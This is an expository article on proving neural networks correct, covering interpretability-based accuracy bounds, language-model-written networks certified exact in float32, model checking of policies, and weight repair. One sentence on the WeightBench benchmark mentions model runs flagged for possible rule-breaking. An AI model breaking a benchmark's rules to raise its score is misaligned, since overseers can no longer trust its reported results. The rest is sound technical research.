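For 20 numbers, running the transformer on every sequence would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof of 88.4% accuracy took less than two minutes.

### Why understanding shortens a proof

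A proof that treats the network as a black box requires looking up 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers in total. The proof with combinations of three uses the network's division into separate parts, which can be written as five tables with 12,800 entries in total. Knowing what is in a table can shorten the proof further. The table of attention scores has a row for each possible last number, and all 64 rows are nearly the same rising list, so C can work with one list and a bound on how far the rows differ from it.

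Gross and colleagues count the numbers that a proof still has to look up and call this count the proof's *unexplained dimensionality*. Across their strategies, shorter proofs generally leave fewer unexplained dimensions. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they also did not know how the weights produce the copying.

Shorter proofs also gave worse bounds overall, because a simplified description leaves out details and the proof has to assume the worst about them. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was tighter for networks whose score table was closer to a single repeated list. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41% of the variation in the clearest case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade an explanation of a network on its accuracy, measured by the tightness of the bound, and its simplicity, measured by the length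 of the proof.

### How small residues add up

The score table is the product of four weight matrices. Its *singular values* measure the strength of the separate patterns in it. In the network studied most closely, the first is about 7,440 and the second about 15, so a single list describes the table well. Removing the main patterns from each matrix leaves what looks like random noise.

This noise has little effect on the network. On the scale of the table, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, and the noise changes the difference between two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. But finding the 1.85 bound requires multiplying out the matrices, which the shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Each entry of the product is a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms. If the terms all had size ε and random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave about 181ε. A proof that uses only their sizes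 has to allow for a sum as large as 32,768ε.

Gross and colleagues compared several ways to bound the noise:

| Method | Largest possible change in a score difference | Equivalent difference between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| bound the last multiplication, row by row | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| bound every multiplication, row by row | 97 | 14 |
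| multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 396 |

With a bound of 43, C can guarantee that the maximum gets a higher score than another number only if that number is at least seven lower. With a bound of 2,732, it cannot guarantee even that 63 gets a higher score than 0, and the proved accuracy is close to zero. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous*. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network's layers doesn't build up. If they are right, understanding the main mechanism better would not remove the problem.

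### Other tasks and larger networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to networks that combine two reorderings of five items, x and y, into one. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 pairs. The paper shows that the networks approximate an idealized one in which the score of an answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. For the right answer, this expression is always the reordering that changes nothing, so the right answer leads the best wrong answer by the same amount for every pair. The proof bounds how far the real network's scores are from the idealized ones and counts the pairs where the difference is too small to change which answer scores highest.

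The proof established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but it ran only three times as fast as trying every pair. Two earlier groups had published conflicting explanations of these networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either. This is good evidence that proofs can expose gaps in an explanation.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network trained to add modulo 59. Its scores are built from cosines of a + b − c, as in the "clock" network. They found that a layer of 512 ReLUs produces these cosines by approximating an integral:

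∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. Each ReLU supplies the area of one rectangle under the curve. The widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve limit the error, so we can bound it from the weights without running the layer on all pairs. The bound applies to the layer's output, not to the share of correct answers.

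In both studies, people had to write the proof for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and proposes a way to generate proofs automatically. It tests the method on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method uses a *crosscoder*, a second network that describes the activity in all layers as a combination of a few features from one shared list. As with a chain of neural surrogates, the proof carries an error bound from layer to layer, and each layer adds a new error. The bound is vacuous for the whole model and informative only within single layers of one type. Much of the new error comes from places where several features affect the same unit. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but the errors are still too large for a useful bound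 on the whole model.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random, untrained weights. Its method estimates the average loss without running the network on samples, and uses less computation than sampling. Such methods would be useful because, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out, a sample is unlikely to contain any example of a very rare catastrophic failure. But an estimate can be too high or too low, so it does not replace a proved bound.

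### What an accuracy bound leaves open

If the only question is how often a network is right on random sequences, testing gives a better figure than the proof. In 10,000 tests, this network would probably make about eight errors, which would show with 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.85%, while the proof establishes a lower bound of 95.3%.

As with card numbers from a single issuer, neither figure applies to other distributions. The 4.7% of sequences not proven correct could include every sequence containing only numbers from 0 to 28, since these make up 4.2% of the total. Gross and colleagues point out that their proofs bound the accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so reweighting the groups gives a bound for another distribution. That bound may be much lower if the inputs common in the new distribution fall in groups where the proven bound is loose.

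The percentage also does not show which sequences the network gets wrong. The proof leaves about 790,000 sequences unproved, but an average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. C's calculation does show which groups passed, so a developer could use the network for those and ordinary code for the rest. The combined program would be exact, provided that the network's arithmetic matches the proof's.

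That last condition is not yet met, because the mathematical argument is about real numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave floating-point rounding to future work. Rounding would probably change an average bound very little, but a single changed answer would make the combined program inexact.

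## Networks written by language models and proved exact

Training left noise in the weights of the networks that find the largest number, and nobody could explain that noise briefly. The proofs about those networks also ignored rounding. Choosing the weights by hand can avoid both problems. The hand-built Luhn network in the first section uses only small whole numbers, and each of its units has a known purpose. Language models can now write such networks too, and researchers have proved some of these networks correct on every input, in the float32 arithmetic they run in.

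### Logic from ReLUs

Ordinary code relies on tests such as "is x at least 18?" and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". A ReLU network can do the same with whole numbers. The difference

ReLU(x − t + 1) − ReLU(x − t)

is 0 for every whole number below t and 1 for every whole number from t upwards. With t = 18, the input 17 gives 0 − 0, the input 18 gives 1 − 0, and the input 40 gives 23 − 22. For two bits p and q,

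ReLU(p + q − 1)

is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is a logical AND. To test whether an age lies between 18 and 64, a network can calculate the step for 18, subtract the step for 65 from 1, and pass both bits to the AND unit. For an input of 17.5 the step would return 0.5, so the network is exact only on whole numbers.

Assembling networks from such parts by hand takes a long time, so researchers have written compilers that do it. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. It gives interpretability researchers networks with a known mechanism to test their methods on. ALTA (Shaw and colleagues, 2025) adds loops. For TracrBench, a language model wrote the RASP programs and Tracr compiled them.

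Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compiling to linear neurons* that nobody had proved a compiler of this kind correct. They proved one correct for Cajal, a minimal language whose programs work with truth values and functions. The compiler turns each program into a linear map, which multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products, without the constants or ReLUs of a full layer.

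The proof depends on how the compiler represents true and false. Suppose true were the number 2 and false the number 5. A function that always returns true would need a weight w with 2w = 2 and 5w = 2, which is impossible. Cajal represents true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1) instead. A function from one truth value to another then becomes a square of four weights, with the output for true in the left column and the output for false in the right:

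```
always true       not

   1  1           0  1
   0  0           1  0
```

A Cajal program must use each variable exactly once, because using a value twice can amount to multiplying it by itself, which no linear map can do. If a program follows Cajal's rules, its result determines what the compiled neurons will return.

Programmers can also leave part of a Cajal program to training. In one example, the program takes an image of a handwritten digit, returns it unchanged if the digit is a 1, and otherwise turns it into a 1. The compiler supplies the "if", but the network has to learn the test for a 1 and the transformation. The correctness theorem does not cover the trained parts.

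A proof that a compiler is correct covers every program it compiles. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so each network it writes needs its own proof.

### Weights from a language model

In the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small networks directly. Their best-known example is a network with 20,486 weights that plays a simplified version of Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra wrote all the weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same layout trained for 500 million steps with reinforcement learning.

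Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. The researchers consider the score of 25 a weak baseline because others have trained networks that score far higher on this game.

To test whether Astra had memorized a Breakout network, the researchers also asked it for networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the normal game scored 0.5 on the mirrored version and 0 on the upside-down one. Astra was apparently working from the game's code.

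Astra did much worse at recognizing handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a rule to translate into weights. Its networks identified about 50% of the images correctly. Matching each image to the closest of the ten average digit images gives 82%, and a trained network with the same layout gives 97%. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks it likely that Astra can work with weights only because it has learned from earlier experiments in which people did so.

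A Breakout score is an average over games, so it doesn't show that a network is exact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore took networks written by a language model, mostly for tasks with a single right answer, and tried to prove them correct.

### Sums without rounding

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits, so the format can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. If a computer adds 1 to 2^24 in this format, it rounds the result back to 2^24. The sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 is therefore 0 if the computer adds from left to right, and 1 if it adds the two large numbers first.

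Bhattacharjee and colleagues rule out such cases by looking at the sizes of the terms before anything cancels. For a unit with whole-number weights w₁, w₂, …, inputs x₁, x₂, … and constant b, let

M = |w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b|

If M is at most 2^24 for every input in the domain, then each partial sum is a whole number between −2^24 and 2^24, whatever order the computer adds the terms in. Float32 represents all of these numbers exactly, so the computer never rounds. In the example above, M is 2^25 + 1, which is over the limit.

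Fractions are allowed if they are multiples of a power of two. If all weights are multiples of 1/4 and all inputs are multiples of 1/2, every product is a multiple of 1/8, so M is counted in eighths. In the network that calculates the day of the week, M reaches about 1.3 million sixteenths, less than a tenth of the limit.

If every layer meets this condition, the float32 network gives the same answers as one with exact arithmetic. Running it once on every input then proves that it is exact on other machines too, even if they do the arithmetic in a different order.

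The theorem assumes that the computer does every multiplication and addition in at least 32-bit precision and rounds each result to the nearest representable number. It does not cover 16-bit formats, some fast methods for convolution layers, or TF32, a faster graphics processor mode that keeps fewer digits.

### All card numbers from 145 totals

Nobody can run the Luhn network on all 10^16 strings. But this network's answer depends only on the Luhn total S, as in the hand-built version. Every working unit in the first layer has the same weights on the digits and a different constant, so it receives S plus that constant. (A network built this way, with bumps of height 10 compared against a constant 5, has 21,360 non-zero weights, exactly the number that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report.)

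A program can therefore read the digits one position at a time and keep only the totals it has reached, instead of the strings that led to them:

```
digits read          0     1     2      3    ...     16
possible strings     1    10   100  1,000    ...   10^16
possible totals      1    10    19     28    ...     145
```

Each digit adds between 0 and 9, so after sixteen digits the total lies between 0 and 144. The program checks that the network outputs "valid" for the fifteen multiples of 10 and "invalid" for the other 130 totals. The network's output and the rule both depend only on the total, so these 145 checks cover all 10^16 strings. The calculation takes 0.11 seconds.

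The researchers' program records the sums in all the first-layer units, along with the remainder that decides the right answer, and merges two cases only if all of these agree. It therefore does not assume that the network works with S. It finds only 145 cases, and that low number is specific to this network. In a trained network, where each unit usually has its own weights, two different strings would rarely produce the same sums in all 192 units, and the list of cases could become almost as long as the list of strings.

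The terms in the output layer add up to at most 44,405. This is far below 2^24, so the proof also holds for the float32 network.

### Fifteen networks

The Luhn network is one of fifteen that the researchers tried to certify. They chose a method to suit each network, and the table shows nine of the networks.

| Task | Domain | How the proof covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculator | 327,680 inputs | runs every input | exact |
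| Day of the week | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | runs every input | exact after one fix |
| Luhn check | 10^16 strings | 145 cases | exact |
| Sudoku validity | all 9^81 filled grids | checks each weight, then a counting argument | exact |
| Is the white king in check? | boards with one white king and the kings apart | SMT solver | exact |
| Finding genes | DNA sequences of any length | 3 states | exact |
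| Distance to a maze's exit | mazes of any size, up to 1.39 million steps | 80 local cases and induction | exact |
| Shortest paths | networks of roads of any size | a local check and induction | exact up to a distance of 4,096 |
| 2024 US income tax | incomes up to $2 million | exact calculation plus a bound on rounding | within $1.90 |

Four more networks are also exact, bringing the total to twelve. They handle Roman numerals, tic-tac-toe, internet routing and counting hydrogen atoms in molecules. For tic-tac-toe, exact means that the network never loses. The remaining two networks decode noisy messages and detect motion in noisy images. No network can always be right on such data, so the researchers compared these two with the best possible statistical method and found them about as good.

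The Sudoku network has 243 units in its first layer, one for each digit in each row, column and box. A unit calculates

ReLU(1 − number of times the digit occurs)

which is 1 if the digit is missing and 0 otherwise. A row has nine cells, so if none of the nine digits is missing, none can occur twice. The same goes for columns and boxes. Once a program has confirmed that every weight has its intended value, this argument covers all 9^81 grids, of which there are about 2 × 10^77.

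The gene finder reads DNA three letters at a time and carries its state forward, like the recurrent networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained on parity. A search from the initial state shows that the network can reach only three states. Each state has 64 possible input triplets, so checking 192 transitions and the corresponding answers proves the network exact on sequences of any length.

The fix was to the day-of-the-week network, where the language model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, so every date came out a day off. A single test would have found this error. According to the researchers' lab notebook, the first versions of the other fourteen networks needed no correction.

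The networks for Roman numerals and income tax use weights such as 0.01, which have no exact binary form, so the 2^24 rule does not apply. The researchers instead bounded the rounding error from layer to layer. The Roman numeral network's output is always within 0.0088 of the right whole number, and any error under 0.5 would still round to that number.

The tax network would be within about two cents of the official schedule if computers did not round. With rounding, the researchers can guarantee only that the error is at most $1.90 for every income and every order of addition, although the largest error they found at whole-dollar incomes in the usual order was $0.18. Most of the uncertainty arises because the network measures income in units of $100,000 and adds and subtracts 30 to switch between the schedules for single people and couples. Float32 numbers near 30 are about 0.0000019 apart,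 which corresponds to 19 cents of income.

### Right up to 4,096

The shortest-path network calculates how far each place on a map is from a starting point, where every road has a whole-number length from 1 to 5. It stores a "closeness" c for each place, which is 4,096 at the starting point and 0 everywhere else. In each round, a place v looks at its neighbours u and updates

c(v) ← the largest of c(v) and c(u) − length of the road from u to v

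After the last round, the network returns 4,096 − c. Suppose a road of length 5 leads from the start to A, and a road of length 3 leads from A to B. After one round, A has a closeness of 4,091. After two rounds, B has a closeness of 4,088, so the network correctly returns a distance of 4,096 − 4,088 = 8.

The proof resembles the one for the Luhn loop. The assertion is that after t rounds

c(v) = max(0, 4,096 − d)

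where d is the shortest distance to v along at most t roads. It holds at the start, and each round preserves it, provided the network really calculates the larger of two numbers. It does this as ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c), where m is the best offer from the neighbours, and the researchers checked all 17 million pairs of values that can occur. The number of rounds must be at least the number of places minus one.

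The assertion also shows where the network stops being exact. Closeness cannot fall below 0, so the network returns 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. If all roads have length 1, the first wrong answer is at a distance of 4,097. If all have length 5, it is at the 820th place along the route, 4,100 from the start. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded both predictions before running the network, and both were right.

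Until then, the network had passed every test on maps of up to 200 places. No shortest path on such a map can be longer than 199 × 5 = 995, so no number of these tests could have exposed the limit. The network also fails in a common 16-bit number format, which can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. The format rounds 4,091, so the network's first step away from the start is already wrong.

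Tests can also miss faults inside the domain. Of 567 faulty networks, 42 passed 20,000 random tests. These included 29 of the 158 faulty versions of the routing network and 12 of the 51 faulty versions of the Luhn network. A routing rule may apply to only one address in a million, so random tests rarely reach it. The certificates correctly classified every altered network.

A certified network gives wrong answers without warning outside its domain, so the researchers list a guard for each one. A program that uses the shortest-path network should treat an answer of 4,096 as "4,096 or more". One that uses the calendar network must check that the date exists and lies between the years 1600 and 2399, because the network returns a weekday for any input. The Sudoku network rejects every unfinished grid as invalid, so its guard first counts the filled cells. The Luhn network needs only a check that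 the input is sixteen digits in the right format, because its certificate covers every such input.

### Thirty new specifications

The fifteen networks are for well-known tasks, and a language model's training data may include similar constructions. So the researchers generated 30 new specifications at random: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars with weeks of five to ten days, and five tax schedules. They gave each specification and a fixed network layout to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model could write a Python program to calculate the weights, but it was not allowed to run the network or search for weights that worked. Its first submission was final.

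All 25 networks for check digits, routing and calendars are exact, with certificates that hold for any order of addition. Each of the five tax networks had a largest error of between 7 and 11 cents at whole-dollar incomes, measured in a single float32 run. None is right to the cent, but all five met the researchers' preset limit of $1. For other orders of addition, the researchers could prove an error below $1 for only one of the five.

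The researchers expected mistakes in constants, like the one in the day-of-the-week network, but found none. The transcripts suggest this is because the model's Python programs in these sessions calculated the constants from the specification, so the model did not have to remember them or do the arithmetic itself.

An open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote networks for the same specifications. In the first round, 23 of 30 passed under the rule that allows tax errors of up to $1. In the second, the model could think for longer and correct its program if Python reported an error, and 25 passed. The comparable figure for Claude is 30 of 30, not its 25 certified networks. Qwen had the most trouble with calendars, where it succeeded in one of ten attempts.

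### Limits of the certificates

The certified networks are small. The largest has 194,618 weights, most of them zero, and none is a transformer. The 30 new specifications have new numbers but belong to familiar families of tasks. The instructions also mentioned a table for each digit as an example of what the model could calculate, which hints at how to build a checksum network. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a language model would succeed on an unfamiliar kind of task.

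The researchers kept their own log of predictions, and no outside party confirmed when they made each prediction. A separate session with a model from the same family wrote the specifications, the scoring program and the reference solutions, so a shared misunderstanding is possible. A bug in a certifying program could also produce a false certificate, as with Murray's robustness certifier. But anyone with the weights can write a separate check for most of these networks in an afternoon and run it in about a minute.

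A certificate proves that a network matches its specification, but not that the specification is correct. A language model supplied the original 2024 tax brackets from memory, and the researchers found no errors when they compared them with the US tax authority's figures. If the specification had contained a wrong threshold or the previous year's rates, the network could still have matched it and received a certificate.

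### Written weights and written code

These proofs are short because the networks have a lot of structure, which comes from an ordinary program. In Astra's Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are not zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that two language models translated the network back into Python without running it. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found from the weights that the network, which ignores the bricks, predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

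Lehmann found similar networks in his study of unpublished puzzle games. When the four strongest language models could design their own networks, 93% of the weights they wrote were exactly zero. Of the others, 90% were small whole numbers or powers of two. The rules of the experiment prohibited fitting weights to data, which favours such networks. He also asked the same models to write Python players for the games:

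| What the four models wrote, with feedback | New-level episodes solved |
|---|---|
| weights for a fixed network | 33–56% |
| a network of their own design, with its weights | 68–90%, average 79% |
| Python with the same limits on loops and size | average 91% |
| Python without these limits | 97–100% |

When the models choose the layout, their networks perform much closer to their Python programs, but the Python is still better. Across nine language models and twenty games, a network written without feedback solved half of a game's episodes only if the same model's Python player also did. This fits Lehmann's hypothesis that the model first works out a program and then expresses it as weights, though he notes that any harder output format might produce the same pattern.

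Written weights also have practical drawbacks. Networks of the models' own design typically needed 36 milliseconds per move on an ordinary processor, while the Python players needed 0.8. Random changes of about one ten-millionth of the typical weight size lowered the success rate in the fixed network from 51% to 31%. Switching to TF32 changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 written networks that Lehmann tested. When he trained the best model's network designs from random starting weights, they solved 1% of the episodes.

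These networks are neural-weight programs by the definition used so far, since their weights determine everything they do, but here the weights serve as an inconvenient programming language. A few of the networks are provably exact on 10^16 inputs, which shows that a program made of weights need not be approximate. This result offers little help with a network trained on examples, whose structure nobody chose.

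Bhattacharjee and colleagues agree that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that runs on its own. They think certified networks could be useful on chips that can run only neural networks, in models that combine learned parts with exact ones, and as test cases with known answers for interpretability methods. For example, a model that reads card numbers from photos could include the Luhn network as its last layers. The certificate would then guarantee a correct checksum for whatever sixteen digits the learned part had read, provided that part encoded each digit as exact zeros and a single exact one.

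## Repairing a policy: accuracy rises and a safety requirement breaks

Most of the networks certified so far answer each input separately, but a network that steers a robot makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations it faces next. The ACAS Xu proofs covered single advisories and did not establish whether an aircraft that follows them avoids a collision. For small environments, one can calculate the probability that a whole sequence of decisions ends well. Dennis Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applied this calculation to networks written by language models. In one of his runs, a repair corrected most of a policy's mistakes, but the policy, which had been safe before the repair, then failed every time.

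### Policies, environments and requirements

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Gross's policies are small ReLU networks. Their inputs are numbers that describe the current state, such as a taxi's position and fuel, and the policy picks the action with the highest output.

The environment is a *Markov decision process*. It has a finite set of states, a start state, the actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

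A requirement such as "reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99" looks like this in the notation Gross uses:

P≥0.99 ( ¬collision U goal )

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A run meets the requirement if the robot reaches the goal and has no collision before then. A robot that stands still forever never collides, but it fails the requirement because it never reaches the goal. Reinforcement learning usually uses rewards instead, and a penalty for collisions only trades collisions off against progress.

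Once we choose a policy, only chance remains. Let x(s) be the probability of success from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision. Everywhere else,

x(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · x(s′)

where P(s → s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy's action. This gives one linear equation for each state. (If the equations have several solutions, the smallest is the right one.) A *probabilistic model checker* solves them numerically. Gross uses one called Storm, together with a tool that runs the network on every state the policy can reach. The check therefore works for any network, and nobody has to understand the weights.

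### Writing, repairing and checking

The language model first receives the environment's code, the requirement, a short description and the layout of the network. It writes all the weights, along with 5 to 20 sample states and the intended action for each. The software runs the network on these states and prompts the model for a correction if the network picks other actions.

The second step uses a dataset of optimal actions, which Storm computes for each state where the outcome is still open. The *accuracy* is the share of these states in which the network picks an optimal action. The language model receives up to 200 wrong decisions and edits the weights. After at most five rounds, the most accurate network goes on to the next step.

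In the third step, Storm computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If this probability is too low, the language model receives it along with the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated episode. The model must infer from these which decisions cause the failure. The process stops when the requirement holds or after five checks, and returns the network with the highest probability. Every returned network is "verified" in the sense that its probability is known, but that probability may still be too low.

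Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each in three environments:

| Environment | Task | States | Weights | Best possible probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole | 17 | 100 | 0.822 |
| Transporter | drive a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid and complete two jobs | 8,560 | 1,606 | 1 |
| Stock Market | turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 14,551 | 1,347 | 1 |

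All 18 policies reached the best possible probability of success before any repair. On the ice, even the best possible policy fails in about 18% of attempts, because the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time.

The environments are public and Frozen Lake is well known, so the language models may have seen similar policies in training. The models also made many clerical errors. Across all experiments, 40 of 95 answers had the wrong shape, and the software caught all of them. Usually, a matrix that should have had 32 rows had one or two too many or too few.

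Gross then checked the six taxi networks written for two jobs, unchanged, on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. Both failures occur after the second job, in states that the two-job requirement doesn't cover because the run has already succeeded, so checking that requirement could not have revealed them.

### The fuel reserve

Because a taxi that runs out of fuel strands its passenger, Gross added a safety requirement: the taxi must complete both jobs and, until it has, must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. Four of the six networks written without this requirement already met it, and the other two met it with probability 0. When the language models were given the requirement, all six runs ended with a policy that met it with probability 1.

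In one of DeepSeek's runs, the first network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the safety requirement with probability 1. Dataset repair raised the accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability fell to 0. One round of model-checking feedback brought it back to 1. Dataset repair can also help. In another of DeepSeek's runs, it fixed a network that had started at probability 0.

A policy with 37.9% accuracy can still behave perfectly because it only has to be right in the states it visits. One job from the start position uses a full tank of 10 units, so a taxi that completes two jobs without detours probably passes through a few dozen of the 6,880 states. After the repair, the policy was still wrong in at most about 110 states, but one wrong decision on the taxi's route is enough to break the requirement.

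A policy with 100% accuracy could still fail. Gross counts an action as optimal if it leaves the best possible probability of success unchanged, assuming optimal choices afterwards. A detour is optimal by this definition if the taxi can replace the fuel it wastes, so a taxi could take the detour every time, score 100%, and never deliver a passenger.

### Three rooms

A robot in three rooms is enough to reproduce the effect. It starts in room A and can go right or left:

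```
room    right                        left
A       goal 0.9, stays in A 0.1     B 0.8, collision 0.2
B       collision                    C
C       collision                    A
```

The correct actions are right in A and left in B and C. Suppose the network ignores its inputs and gives "right" a constant score of 1 and "left" a score of 0, so the robot always goes right. The network is correct in one room out of three. But the robot never enters B or C, and

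x(A) = 0.9 + 0.1·x(A)

so x(A) = 1. The robot always reaches the goal.

Someone who looks only at accuracy might raise the score for "left" to 2. This corrects the action in B and C and breaks it in A, so accuracy rises from 33% to 67%. The robot now goes round in circles. From B it moves to C and then back to A, so x(B) = x(A), and

x(A) = 0.8·x(B) = 0.8·x(A)

The only solution is x(A) = 0. Each lap is 80% safe, but the robot never stops making laps and eventually collides.

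A complete repair also needs a weight of −2 from an input that is 1 only in room A. The score for "left" is then 0 in A and 2 in the other rooms, and all three actions are correct. In an environment with 6,880 states, a policy that was wrong only in the start state would be 99.99% accurate and could still fail every time.

In programming, a *regression* is a change that breaks something that used to work. Programmers guard against regressions by rerunning old tests after each change. Gross's procedure doesn't compute the probability until after the dataset repair. If it had also computed it before the repair, it could have kept the original fuel-reserve network.

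### What the computed probability covers

Accuracy over states differs from the probability of success. Gross measured accuracy on every state in the dataset, so the figure had no sampling error, but it was still misleading because accuracy counts a state the taxi never visits as much as the start state.

Simulated runs estimate the right quantity, but with uncertainty. If 299 runs all reached the goal without a collision, the zero-failure bound would support a success probability of at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. Storm's calculation covers every possible run, with a small numerical error. To allow for that error, Gross accepted any result within 0.0001 of the best possible, so a policy that failed once in 20,000 attempts would have passed.

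The result is only as accurate as the model of the environment. Suppose going right in the real room A leads to the goal 85% of the time, leaves the robot in place 10% of the time and causes a collision the remaining 5%. The true probability of success would be 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94, but the model checker, using the original table, would still compute 1.

The number of states also grows quickly. Two taxis with 8,560 states each have up to 73 million combined states. Gross's largest environment had 16,496 states, and his largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 units.

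Storm computes the optimal actions for the dataset, so in environments this small it can already produce an optimal policy as a table. To be useful, a network has to do something the table can't, such as handle a third job that the table leaves out. Gross suggests that a verified policy could serve as a safe fallback, or that the same feedback could repair policies produced by training.

### Why weights are harder to repair than code

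Suppose a programmer finds that the Luhn function has `d > 10` where it should have `d > 9`. The two conditions differ only when d is 10, which happens only when a doubled position contains a 5. The correction therefore cannot change the result for the 43% of strings that have no 5 in the eight doubled positions. Only one of the twenty cases in the proof of the loop needs to be rechecked.

The hand-built Luhn network has no such boundary to limit the effect of a change. Its bump at 10 includes the term −2·ReLU(S − 10), where S is the Luhn total. If the −2 becomes −1.9, the "valid" output gains 0.1·(S − 10) for every total above 10. From a total of 16 upwards, this gain exceeds the constant 0.5 on the other output, so the network accepts almost every string. A small change to code can also affect many inputs, as changing the 10 in `total % 10` would, but a programmer can tell from the code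 which inputs reach a line. In a trained network, most units respond to many inputs that have different correct answers.

Lehmann measured how much change written weights can take. He started from the networks that language models had written for his puzzle games and trained them further with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. He also asked the language models for weights that would tolerate random noise. The figures are the share of episodes solved on new levels:

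| | Ordinary written weights | Written to tolerate noise |
|---|---|---|
| before any change | 57% | 48% |
| with noise of 1/10,000 of the typical weight size | 5% | 45% |
| after the first training update | 4% | 10% |
| after a random change as large as that update | 5% | 14% |

A random change did about as much damage as the training update, so the size of the update seems to matter more than its direction. The noise-tolerant weights also failed, because the first update changed them by about 0.1% of their overall size, compared with 0.003% for the ordinary weights. The evidence comes mainly from three or four families of games and one network layout.

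Repairs in the other direction mostly replaced the network. When Lehmann asked language models to fix networks that training had left almost useless, the two successful models reached 27% to 96%. But in 21 of 23 cases they changed more than 99.9% of the weights, so little of the original network was left to preserve.

### Measuring the damage of a repair

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, include side effects in the score. Thirteen of their 42 tasks ask a language model to repair a network, for example to stop a small language model from repeating itself or to fix a failing control policy. The score is

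S = gain · e^(−2.23·D) · (1 − 0.1·u) · (1 − 0.1·c)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves, D is the loss of performance on other tasks, and u and c are the shares of the editing and computing budgets used. A full repair that lowers performance on other tasks by 10 points scores at most 0.8. D is an average, so a repair that breaks one input in a thousand loses only 0.2% of its score.

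On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.404, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.571 on the nine tasks it attempted. These are lower bounds, because runs that the software flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. Marasini and colleagues blame collateral damage for many failures, but they publish only combined scores, which do not separate damage from repairs that didn't work.

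### Edits that stay local

Some repairs to trained networks leave other behaviour almost unchanged. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a network's weights and compute new ones without gradient descent. A program could try up to eight versions of an edit, and the researchers discarded any that lost too much of the network's old performance.

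One network translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Its training data included "jump" only on its own, and it got every longer command with "jump" wrong. Editing 257 weights raised the score on those commands from 0% to 99.8% without changing the score on old commands. Of these weights, 128 encode the word "jump" and affect nothing unless it appears. The edit moved them to the average of the codes for "walk", "look" and "run", so the network could treat "jump" like those words. The other 129 allow the network to output the action for jumping.

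Another edit used eight demonstrations to teach a simulated robot to pick up objects. The robot's success rate rose from 0% to 98.4% on the new task and by 0.4 percentage points on the old one. Li and colleagues also wrote down the rule the edit was supposed to add. In all 2,000 test episodes, this rule correctly predicted whether the robot would succeed. Predicting the edit's effects in this way is close to tracing the effects of a change in code.

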